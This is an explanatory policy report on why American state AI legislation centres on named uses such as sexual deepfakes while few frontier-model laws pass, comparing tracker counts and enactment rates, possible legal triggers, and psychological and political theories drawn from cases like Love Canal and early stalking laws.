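# Why AI laws target named applications and miss general-purpose capabilities

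## What does the claim say, and what can an AI law attach to?

American states have passed many laws on particular uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and few on the most powerful AI models. The clearest case is sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic sexual images and videos. 46 of the 50 states had enacted laws on them by January 2026, though some cover only child sexual abuse material, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019–Present*. Only California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* compared those laws in October 2026. Massachusetts may follow with a bill that would have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI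 evals*). The state's Senate has passed this provision, but the House version of the bill lacks it, and the session ends on January 5, 2027.

But the number of states with a law is a poor measure of its reach. A state's deepfake law mostly binds people in that state, while a frontier law binds a few companies that sell their models everywhere. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

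In almost every state, a bill becomes law when both chambers of the legislature pass the same text before the session ends and the governor signs it or lets it become law unsigned. A large enough majority in the legislature can override a veto. States matter here because they have been acting "in the absence of federal legislation" (Brookings, *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress*, 2025). When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the state's frontier AI statute in July 2026, he was still complaining that Congress had "so far been unwilling" to pass a similar law (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

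One explanation for the imbalance is that lawmakers act on problems that people can picture and name, and that the abilities of a general-purpose model are hard to picture or name. This bundles together three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. Named applications get rules first. A named application is a use of AI that the public and the law call by one familiar word, such as deepfake or facial recognition.
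2. Salience and nameability are the cause. Salience is how much attention a problem holds among the public, the press and lawmakers at a given time. Nameability is how easily a short term that people share, and that a statute can define, picks the problem out.
3. General-purpose capabilities therefore go without rules. These are things a model can do that serve many uses, good and bad, such as writing code or inferring who someone is.

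Testing whether named applications get rules first requires looking at both the number of laws enacted and the share of introduced bills that become law. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that "only a handful" of bills each session, among thousands of AI bills, address frontier safety. With so few introduced, few would become law even if they passed at the same rate as other bills. If they do pass at that rate, the question becomes why so few legislators write them.

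Counting laws can't establish the cause. Most states already had statutes against distributing pornographic images of people without their consent, and MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* describes legislators amending those statutes to cover AI-generated images. Extending an existing offence is easier than creating a regulatory scheme, which might explain why these laws passed quickly even without victims who are easy to picture or a catchy word. Federal pressure is another possible cause, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

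The claim that general-purpose capabilities go without rules is false if taken literally, since three states have frontier AI laws. A weaker version may be true, because those laws concentrate on the most severe potential harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and don't cover most of what a model can do. But older law covers some of the rest. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper on what should trigger AI rules, point out that many foreseeable bad uses, including identity fraud, are already illegal. The "therefore" in the claim also needs its own support, since capabilities might lack rules because companies lobbied against them, or because legislators decided after consideration that regulation was the wrong tool.

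### Salience and nameability

Salience and nameability are easy to confuse because deepfakes have plenty of both. Job loss is also highly salient. Fear that AI will automate people's work "looms over many discussions about the technology", according to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for state lawmakers, which notes that Hollywood writers went on strike partly over it. But although everyone knows what "job loss" means, the phrase is of little use to someone drafting a statute. A firm that adopts an AI tool and employs fewer people two years later may have cut jobs because of the tool, a recession, or a failed product. The drafter has to say which of these counts and who owes what to whom. LawAI adds that rapid and uneven progress makes it hard even to identify which professions are most at risk.

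Legislators can regulate a clearly defined part of a broader problem. Tennessee did this with the ELVIS Act, which extended an artist's publicity rights (control over the commercial use of one's identity) to AI-generated voices. A copied voice has an owner and a copier, so the statute can specify whose permission the copier needs. LawAI thought broader laws on automation were unlikely in the near future. That forecast is less certain now, because in September the Governor of California announced what the state calls first-in-the-nation worker protections (*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Low nameability seems to make legislation harder but not impossible.

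Frontier models have a different naming problem because they go by too many names. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists "dual-use foundation models" from a US executive order, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" from the European Union's AI Act, and "frontier models" from researchers, companies and some legislators. The terms refer to similar systems but are not synonyms. Even a single term can be defined in different ways. States have passed deepfake laws even though they disagree about what counts as "digitally altered" content.

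The explanation can't be tested if a problem counts as nameable because a legislature defined it, since every law would then confirm the explanation. A fair test needs evidence of nameability from before the first bill appeared, such as whether the press and the public already used one term for the problem.

### Models, capabilities and agents

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training. Developers feed the program data and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve, instead of writing rules for each task. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, most of which its developer did not choose in advance.

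The breadth comes from the training data. A language model first learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, across text that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe as representing nearly the entire internet. That text includes contracts, recipes, condolence letters and computer programs. As the model gets better at predicting all of these, it gains some skill at producing them, so developers don't have to build each skill separately. Further training makes the model better at following instructions and at particular kinds of work. The user then picks the task, usually by typing a request. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that businesses also often adapt such models to specific fields. One model can be used in a tutoring app, a hospital's billing software and a fraudster's toolkit, and the developer may not know about any of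 these uses.

A capability is something a model can do, while a use is something a person does with it. LawAI gives the example of phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. A model that can write them can also write ordinary marketing copy. Similarly, detailed knowledge of virology could help someone design a weapon or a vaccine. A rule that removes a capability therefore prevents its good uses as well as its bad ones, while a rule against one bad use leaves the capability available for other bad uses.

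Capabilities are also uneven. Bengio and colleagues call them "jagged" because, in early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions and still miscount the objects in a picture. A regulator therefore can't infer from a model's result on one task how it will do on another that looks easier.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email, code or payments. When a user asks about flights, a chatbot writes an answer, whereas an agent may search the airlines' sites, compare prices, fill in the passenger's details and pay. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes generalist agents as a shared core with interchangeable tools and memory, which lets a company reuse the same agent for coding, web research and office paperwork.

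The tools are becoming less specific too. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 tools built on MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other software. General-purpose tools, which work in open settings such as the web, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the period studied. Of those general-purpose downloads, 94% involved tools that take actions, such as operating a browser or running whatever code the agent writes. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, but it's hard to predict what anyone will do with a tool like that.

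### What a law can attach to

Every statute needs a trigger, some fact that decides whether it applies. For a narrow system the choice hardly matters. Facial recognition software does one thing, so the model, the product and the use nearly coincide, and a law that names one of them catches the others. With a general-purpose model they come apart, and a legislature has to choose among four:

- A use. In Michigan it is illegal to make AI-generated sexual imagery of someone without their written consent, according to 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*.
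- A type of product. A California bill, not a law when Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) listed it, aims to prohibit chatbot toys.
- A model's capability, or the computing power that went into training it as a stand-in. The Illinois frontier law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.
- A company. The same Illinois law puts its heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

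One statute can combine triggers, as Illinois's does. The trigger is also separate from what the law requires once it is met. Illinois doesn't prohibit crossing the 10^26 threshold, but a company that crosses it and is also above the revenue threshold must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The choice of trigger usually determines who has to comply. California's frontier law, for example, applies to model developers, not to businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers (MultiState, 2025).

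A use-based rule, one that applies because of what someone does with AI, works well when the legislature knows which use it is worried about. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that for frontier models it mostly won't know, because the possible uses are too many and too new for generalist lawmakers to foresee. Naming one use leaves out the rest, and a rule written broadly enough to cover them all also catches a lot of harmless activity. Their example of an overly broad rule is Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required impact assessments wherever AI made decisions with a material effect on access to things like jobs, loans or housing. It defined "decision" so widely that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the post. This drafting problem is probably the best argument that nameability matters, and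 it doesn't depend on legislators responding to headlines.

Product rules have a long record in medicine, where the law applies drug by drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this suits drugs because a pill doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, whereas a company can change an AI system at any time and attackers keep finding new ways to subvert it. A simpler difficulty is defining the product. A ban on chatbot toys covers a talking bear, but it may not cover a child talking to a general chatbot on a parent's phone, depending on how the drafters defined "toy".

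A capability-based rule would regulate a model according to what it can do, but experts still dispute which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous capability triggered the law, developers would have a reason not to look for one. The European Union's AI Act avoids part of this problem by defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, without setting a fixed figure, as the Center for Data Innovation notes.

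American states have used training compute instead. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives three reasons for this: within a given type of model, more compute goes with more capability; compute is fairly easy to measure; and the cost of such large training runs automatically exempts small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the link between training compute and capability is weakening. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, partly because it used more computation on each answer, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't count. Training compute is also harder to measure than it sounds. For example, if a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, it is unclear whether the repeated work should count twice. These objections seem right that compute is an imprecise measure, but they matter less if the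 aim is only to identify the few leading developers.

For that aim, Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer an entity-based rule, which applies to AI based on which company develops or runs it, whatever the use. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into broadly capable models. Spending changes more slowly than model design, and legislators can understand it without knowing how training works. Banks and insurers are already regulated this way. Like a compute threshold, the rule doesn't require legislators to name any use, so it would help if the lack of names is what keeps them from regulating general-purpose models. Its weakness is that it leaves out developers who spend less. LawAI warns that where entering a market is cheap, rules on incumbents may move the activity to less scrupulous providers. Frontier development is currently expensive. Ball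 and Ramakrishnan put it at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars per system, with five to ten American firms involved. LawAI's concern will become more serious if smaller firms learn to build comparable models for much less.

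## Which AI uses have actually received laws?

Deepfakes have received far more laws than any other AI use. Of the 144 AI-related laws that American states enacted in 2025, 67 restrict deepfakes, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Another 22 govern only how public agencies use AI, and 27 contain no mandates (for example, they set up study task forces or allow tests of self-driving cars). The remaining 28 put duties on companies that build or use AI.

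Those 28 include the California and New York frontier laws, but most are much narrower. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists 26 that governors had signed by late November, and 21 of them apply only to a particular profession or use. Some deal with companion chatbots, which people use for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship. Others cover how health insurers decide whether a treatment is necessary, software that helps landlords coordinate rents, and customer service at food delivery companies. Facial recognition is much better known than these uses, but it appears in only one of the 26, a Colorado law that lets schools use it under certain conditions. The list therefore fits the claim that states regulate narrow uses better than the claim that they regulate well-known ones.

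### How often do the bills pass?

Deepfakes might lead simply because legislators introduced more bills about them. The enactment rate, which is the share of introduced bills that become law, corrects for this. The figures in MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), which run to about August of that year, are detailed enough to work it out:

- States had introduced 1,080 AI bills, of which 301 were about deepfakes. They had enacted 68 of the 301, or about 23%.
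- Less than 11% of all 1,080 bills had become law, which is at most 118.
- Without the deepfake bills, that leaves at most 50 laws from 779 bills, or about 6%.

For comparison, MultiState puts the average enactment rate for state bills on all subjects at less than 15%. The rate was higher for deepfake bills and much lower for the other AI bills.

The 6% figure is probably too low for the full year, because California's governor signs many bills in the autumn. MultiState's final totals for 2025 were 1,208 bills and 144 laws. If the number of deepfake bills stayed near 301, about 8.5% of the other bills became law, compared with 22% of deepfake bills. A deepfake bill was roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times as likely to pass as another AI bill, depending on the cut-off date.

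Ballotpedia, which tracks deepfake bills separately, gives a similar rate of enactment. Its *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) reports 64 laws by 10 July from about 335 bills, some of which carried over from 2024.

The best 2025 source on chatbots and frontier models is *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), published by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. It covers 210 bills that could affect companies but excludes changes to criminal law and bills on elections, and so most deepfake bills. Chatbots made up 3.8% of the bills (eight or nine) and frontier models 2.9% (six or seven). Of the 20 bills with direct consequences for industry that had passed both chambers, five were about chatbots. Governors had not yet acted on nine of the 20. California's governor later vetoed one of the five chatbot bills, so the table below counts four.

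| Topic (2025) | Source | Bills | Laws | Enactment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | MultiState | 301 | 68 | 23% |
| Deepfakes | Ballotpedia | about 335 | 64 | 19% |
| Government use | MultiState | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| Health care | MultiState | 83 | 9 | 11% |
| All other AI topics | MultiState | 632 | at most 28 | at most 4% |
| Chatbots | Gluck and colleagues | 8 or 9 | 4 | 44–50% |
| Frontier models | Gluck and colleagues | 6 or 7 | 2 | 29–33% |

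The last MultiState row assumes that no bill falls under two topics.

Bills on government use of AI passed almost as often as deepfake bills, although measures like Texas's inventory of state AI systems probably interest few voters. The 20% rate does depend on a narrow definition of the topic. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* puts 223 bills under "public-sector governance", more than under any other theme. MultiState's final count of 22 public-sector laws is about 10% of that number. The two sources define the category differently, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that bills on government use may have passed at an ordinary rate.

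Frontier bills in the table passed at a higher rate than deepfake bills, but there were far too few to establish that they had a better chance of becoming law. The rate also depends on which bills count as frontier bills. Gluck and colleagues put another 5.4% of their bills under "AI safety", which includes measures like mandatory safety testing. Adding those bills lowers the rate to around 12%, still close to the average for all state bills. So frontier laws seem to be rare mainly because legislators introduce few frontier bills, not because the bills fail unusually often. The two that passed in 2025 came from California and New York, two of the four most populous states.

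Broad rules on automated decisions did much worse. These bills target algorithmic discrimination, where software used for decisions such as hiring or lending treats people worse because of race or another protected trait. Legislators introduced dozens of "comprehensive" bills on it in 2025, and all of them failed, according to *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), the annual count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy. A Virginia bill passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed it. Algorithmic discrimination has a name and recognisable victims, so these failures count against a simple version of the claim that names and victims produce laws.

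The same failures help explain why bills about a specific use or context had the lowest enactment rate in the FPF data, at 15%, compared with 24% for bills about a specific technology and 26% for bills about liability. FPF's "use" group includes broad bills on automated decisions as well as narrow ones on, say, AI in therapy. The broad bills pull the group's average down, so the 15% rate isn't good evidence that narrow bills are harder to pass.

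### What has changed in 2026?

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports, from the NYU count, that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026. By the same point in 2025, 39 states had enacted 121, and the total for that full year was 159.

Companion chatbots were the most active topic. States enacted 14 laws on them or similar products, up from two in 2025, but legislators had introduced more than 100 bills, so the enactment rate was below 14%. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 bills across 37 states, though it covers chatbots of all kinds. The year before, FPF had found eight or nine bills. The scope of the two counts may differ, but most of the growth in chatbot laws clearly came from the increase in bills, which passed at an unremarkable rate.

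Deepfake legislation has slowed slightly. Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, reports 58 new laws by late July, down from 64 by the same point in 2025. Forty-eight states already had a law on sexual deepfakes, up from 45 a year earlier, so few were left to pass a first one.

All of these 2026 figures are partial. NYU publishes its annual total in December, and its July count came before a busy end to California's session. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September the state's governor had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, while other bills, on subjects from employment to advertising, awaited a decision. A year-end summary from the technology trade association CCIA (2026) adds that California enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, which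 are AI copies of a real person's voice or appearance. The number of bills has also kept growing, to more than 1,500 in 45 states, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) from Engine, a policy group for startups.

### Why do the trackers disagree?

Counts of AI laws for 2025 vary by source. MultiState counts 144 (145 on another of its pages), NYU counts 159, and *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives roughly 100. FPF lists only 27 enacted state measures in total from 2023 to 2025.

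The counts differ mostly because each organisation defines an AI law differently. MultiState's very broad definition includes facial recognition, self-driving cars and budget items for AI education. FPF focuses on what companies might have to comply with, so it excludes most of these.

Counts of bills are even less stable than counts of laws. Legislators in New York and several other states often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, which makes two bills for one possible law. MultiState merges the New York pairs when it counts laws but not when it counts bills, which lowers enactment rates. Ballotpedia found 34 deepfake bills in New York in 2025, which could represent far fewer separate proposals. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, 23 of the 44 states that began the second year of a two-year session in 2026 let unfinished bills continue, while in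 the other 21 sponsors had to reintroduce them. A bill that had not passed by the end of 2025 could therefore still be pending or have expired, depending on the state.

Trackers' counts also contain errors. MultiState's August figures list 68 enacted deepfake laws and also 68 enacted laws on sexual deepfakes. That looks like an error, since Ballotpedia classed only 42 of its 64 deepfake laws as laws on sexual deepfakes. MultiState's deepfake total then fell to 65 in November and ended the year at 67, presumably because MultiState reclassified a few laws.

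The largest disagreement is with a University of Denver tracker. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law* has 125 deepfake bills in 2025, less than half of MultiState's 301, and an enactment rate of roughly 8%. Part of the gap in bills may be that CAID's yearly figures cover only states with calendar-year sessions. The rate has worse problems:

- The 8% doesn't match CAID's own table, where about 12 laws from about 200 regulatory bills gives 6%.
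- That table has only about 23 enacted deepfake laws since 2019. Ballotpedia had found 174 by July 2025. CAID's own text says that more than two dozen states have laws on election deepfakes alone.
- CAID found no deepfake bills at all in Michigan, which has a law against sexual deepfakes.

The likely cause is CAID's search method, which finds only bills that contain both one of its main AI keywords and a deepfake-related term. A bill that extends an old statute to "digitally altered" images may never mention AI. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) analysed 319 deepfake bills from 2019 to 2024. Adding MultiState's 301 for 2025 gives about 620, whereas CAID has just over 400 up to April 2026. The MultiState and Ballotpedia rates of around 20% are much more credible than CAID's.

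CAID also describes the DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill on sexual deepfakes, as signed into law in 2024, which appears to be wrong. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists one federal AI law for 2023 to 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and MultiState also knew of only one major AI-specific federal law in 2025.

### What do the counts leave out?

Counting laws gives each one the same weight. Utah's SB 332, which mostly postponed the expiry of an existing AI law, adds as much to the 2025 total as California's frontier law. Texas's broad AI statute also counts as one law, even though legislators removed many of its duties on private companies before passing it. Connecticut's 2026 law protects whistleblowers at frontier developers but doesn't require the safety frameworks or incident reports that California and New York require, so whether it counts as a frontier law depends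 on the definition used.

Counts also rise when a state legislates again on a subject it has already covered. Ballotpedia counts 174 deepfake laws, an average of more than three per state. In the European Union, by contrast, a single law, the AI Act, bans certain uses and also sets duties for general-purpose models. A tracker would count it once, so you can learn very little from comparing the number of American and European AI laws.

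Some of the laws in the totals are not currently in force. Ryan counts 33 states that have enacted laws on political deepfakes, but the ones in Massachusetts and Hawaii are no longer in effect. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* lists 31 states and notes that courts blocked laws in California and Hawaii because they probably violate free-speech protections. Even when a law is in force, its listing in a tracker doesn't show that a prosecutor has ever used it.

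The totals also don't show why legislators passed more laws on a topic. The jump in companion chatbot laws followed President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which aimed to challenge state AI laws but named child safety as an area to leave to the states. Legislators may have turned to chatbots because parents were worried, or because the federal government was less likely to challenge laws protecting children. Babwah Brennen thinks the topic would probably have drawn a lot of attention without the order, but that the exemption may have reduced how much the order discouraged states from legislating.

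## How can a vivid case and a name turn into a law?

Counts of AI laws don't explain why a legislator writes a bill about one use of AI and not another. Psychologists, political scientists and legal scholars have each described part of a possible route from an event to a statute, mostly while studying other subjects. Combined, their accounts give a sequence like this:

1. Something happens that people find easy to recall.
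2. News coverage repeats it until most people have heard of it.
3. Advocates give the problem a name and someone to blame.
4. A legislator turns the name into a legal definition.
5. Legislators in other states copy the text.

The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others, and some laws pass without most of them. Texas's inventory of state AI systems, for instance, probably didn't need a vivid case or a campaign.

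### Why do some risks alarm the public?

The first step relies on the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described it in 1973, asked people whether letters such as K appear more often first or third in English words. Most chose first, because words that start with K are easier to think of, but K is more common in third place. Similarly, someone who has just read about a plane crash may overestimate the danger of flying.

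A vivid risk can also make people ignore probability almost entirely. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) described the cancer risk from arsenic in water in vivid terms and asked people what they would pay to eliminate it. The amount did not change when the risk was ten times larger. In a second experiment, people wanted about the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful electric shock as to accept a certain one. Sunstein and Zeckhauser think governments neglect probability too, but they support this with examples, such as reactions to shark attacks, rather than an experiment on officials.

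These are errors by individuals. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) adds two social effects to explain why millions of people come to fear the same thing at the same time. People who know little about a risk treat other people's worry as evidence, so each newly worried person makes the danger look more real to the next. People with doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Both effects make the alarming view more common in public, and therefore easier to recall and more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein call this loop an availability cascade. In their terms, an availability entrepreneur is anyone who tries to start one, whether a campaigner, a company or an official.

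Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a dump that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 stories in the local newspaper alarmed a resident, Lois Gibbs. She went door to door, became president of the homeowners' association, and planned to take a child's and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. The state health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided for spending $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein cite follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends among the residents, and they conclude that nobody has proved the site was ever a significant danger.

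However, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was already drafting a law on abandoned waste before the 1978 coverage. Kuran and Sunstein still consider the publicity crucial to the law's passage. That seems only partly right to me, since the cascade probably produced the votes and set the timing, but much of the idea came from officials.

Their second case produced no statute, so a count of laws would miss it. Alar was a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that it would give cancer to about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to it. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, but demand for apples had already collapsed. The manufacturer stopped selling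 Alar in the United States, apparently to avoid a costly fight with regulators.

Kuran and Sunstein say they picked cases where they thought the evidence of danger was weak, so their examples can't show how often cascades mislead people. They also think such campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto neglected problems, and they list the struggle for Black civil rights as an example of a cascade. So if a cascade led to a deepfake law, that would not be evidence that the law was a mistake.

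Many striking events lead to nothing, and an event seems to lead to policy change only when people are ready to use it. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He called such events focusing events, meaning sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at nearly the same time. Earthquakes had an organised community of scientists and engineers who could use each disaster to argue for policies they already wanted. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and they led to less policy debate despite the damage they did.

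Some evidence suggests that politicians follow public attention to AI. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public tweets about AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. Public attention tended to come first, but only when the public was discussing AI's economic side, not its ethics. This fits poorly with an explanation that relies on sympathetic victims. State legislators may behave differently. *Bottom Up?*, an analysis of more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, found that they respond to local concerns and regional media as well as national debates. Both studies measure what politicians talk about, and tweeting takes much less effort than sponsoring a bill.

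### How does a worry become a bill?

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989) that people treat a bad situation as a political problem only once they attribute it to human action. Advocates therefore try to show that somebody caused an apparent accident, and the people they accuse try to show the opposite. Blame is easy to assign for a sexual deepfake, because somebody chose to create the image. It is harder to assign for a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, because the software company, the police and a blurry photograph may all have contributed. When nobody has misused a dangerous capability yet, advocates can only point to someone who might.

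Felstiner, Abel and Sarat described a similar sequence for private disputes in their 1981 article on "naming, blaming, claiming". A person recognises an experience as an injury, decides that someone else is at fault, and then asks that person for a remedy. In one of their examples, shipyard workers took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. Asbestosis, a lung disease, became a basis for compensation only when the workers started to see their condition as a problem. "Naming" here means recognising an injury and doesn't require a new word. The theory is about individuals with grievances, so it applies to legislatures only by analogy.

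The sponsor of a bill has to decide what kind of problem it addresses. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* studied state AI legislation from 2019 to 2022, when AI had no policy area of its own. Advocates could attach a proposal to whichever existing area offered the best chance of success, a practice the paper calls "subsystem shopping". Avoiding areas where the parties were already fighting helped early AI bills win support from both. This may give narrow bills an advantage that has little to do with vividness. A bill about AI in insurance pricing can go to people who already regulate insurance, but no existing group is obviously responsible for a bill about what a general-purpose model can do.

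Once one state has a workable definition, legislators elsewhere can copy it, which takes much less work than starting from nothing. They also share language for bills that don't target named applications. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes Democratic state lawmakers sharing and adapting bill language in a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators". Copying alone therefore can't explain why deepfake laws spread to almost every state and frontier laws to only three.

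### What does a name add to a vivid case?

A vivid event can produce a law without any new name. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, a White House commission took 45 days to propose new security measures. President Clinton signed most of them into law within a month of the commission's report, although investigators had found no evidence of a bomb. People already had words for bombs and airport security. Algorithmic discrimination, by contrast, has a name but probably no single event that most people could recall, and the comprehensive bills on it failed in 2025.

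The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) gives the best-known account of what happens when a harm has no name. It discusses Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly harassed her. Her claim for unemployment benefits failed after she struggled to explain why she had left and gave "personal reasons". Women who met to discuss experiences like hers then settled on the term "sexual harassment". American courts later treated such harassment at work as a form of sex discrimination, which a 1964 law already prohibited. The name changed how people used an old law, so its effect wouldn't show up in a count of new statutes either. Even before the term existed, Wood presumably knew that the professor had mistreated her, but she had no way to make an official understand it or to show that it was happening to other women too.

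Experiments also suggest that names help people learn categories. In *Finding Categories Through Words* (2020), the psychologists Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan had people learn to sort items by colour or shape. Some of the colours and shapes were easy to name in English, and others were not. The sorting rules were equally complex, but people learned faster and more accurately when the colours or shapes were easy to name.

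Sorting colours is very different from drafting a statute, which legislators do with lawyers and plenty of time, so the result is more relevant to the public and the press. Someone who knows the word "deepfake" can recognise a second incident as another example, and a reporter can search for more. Without a shared word, similar incidents may look like unrelated stories, and AI incident databases that rely on news reports will have the same problem.

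### Stalking laws after 1990

No American state had a crime of stalking before 1990. The National Institute of Justice's *Domestic Violence, Stalking, and Antistalking Legislation* (1996) explains that stalking is difficult to address because it consists of a series of acts that may each be legal, such as sending flowers, writing love notes or waiting outside someone's workplace. One victim, Jane McAllister, told the Senate that a man had followed her, phoned her repeatedly and threatened to dig up her body after she died. The police said they could do nothing until he assaulted her.

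*Stalking Strangers and Lovers*, by Lowney and Best, describes early, failed attempts by victims and campaigners to draw attention to what people would later call stalking. During the 1980s, tabloids began to use "stalking", a word from hunting, for obsessed fans who pursued celebrities. In July 1989, one of these fans shot and killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, and talk shows and magazines covered the problem heavily. Soon afterwards, former husbands and boyfriends murdered four women in Orange County, California, three of whom had restraining orders. California passed the first stalking law in 1990, and another 47 states had followed by October 1993.

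Legislators did this with very little data. The National Institute of Justice's *Project To Develop a Model Anti-Stalking Code for States*, published that same month, still listed as open research questions whether stalking was new and how common it had been 20 years earlier. Three years later, estimates of the number of stalkers in the country ranged from 20,000 to 200,000. That fits the idea that a memorable case and a word can produce laws before anyone has measured the problem. But the problem turned out to be large. The Office for Victims of Crime's *Strengthening Antistalking Statutes* (2002) cites a study estimating that 1 in 12 women and 1 in 45 men had been stalked in their lifetimes.

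The famous case was also unlike the typical one. Some advocates for battered women believed that up to 80% of stalking happened in a domestic context, but press coverage reflected this only later. One observer called the first wave of laws a "hodgepodge of flawed statutes". Many didn't specifically prohibit threats against people outside the victim's family, such as a new partner. Some were almost unenforceable because they required prosecutors to prove both specific intent and a credible threat.

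In 1992 Congress ordered the development of a model stalking law. Under the model code, a stalker is someone who purposely and repeatedly (at least twice) follows or threatens a specific person in a way that would make a reasonable person fear injury or death. The stalker must know, or have reason to know, that the victim will feel this fear, and the victim must actually feel it. Because the code defines the offence by a pattern of conduct and its effect, it doesn't need to list acts such as sending flowers, writing letters or making phone calls. The popular name had helped get laws passed, but it took several more years to work out what it should mean in court.

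Stalking illustrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence for it. The killing and the popular use of the word came so close together that nobody can separate their effects. The law also had a real gap, which legislators might eventually have closed under any name. In 1993 Maine had no stalking law and used its existing statute against terrorizing people instead, according to the National Institute of Justice.

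### Do stories about victims persuade people?

Campaigners often assume that one identifiable victim moves people more than statistics about thousands, but the classic evidence for this has not held up well. *Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) found that people donated more to help one starving child than to help millions in need. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, records a failed attempt to repeat the study in 2024. Maier and colleagues, who ran it, estimated the effect at zero, and even an effect at the top of their confidence interval would explain only about 0.3% of the variation in responses.

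One possible reason is that the original appeals differed in more than the number of victims. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that the version about one child had a photograph, a story and an explanation of how the money would help, while the statistical version had only bullet points. They showed 1,085 Americans nearly identical appeals describing either one girl, Rokia, or girls across Kenya. People's feelings, intended donations and support for government aid did not differ significantly between the two. An earlier experiment with 924 people, about mothers in poverty, also found no difference. Both experiments could have missed a very small effect, but an effect that small wouldn't explain a wave of laws.

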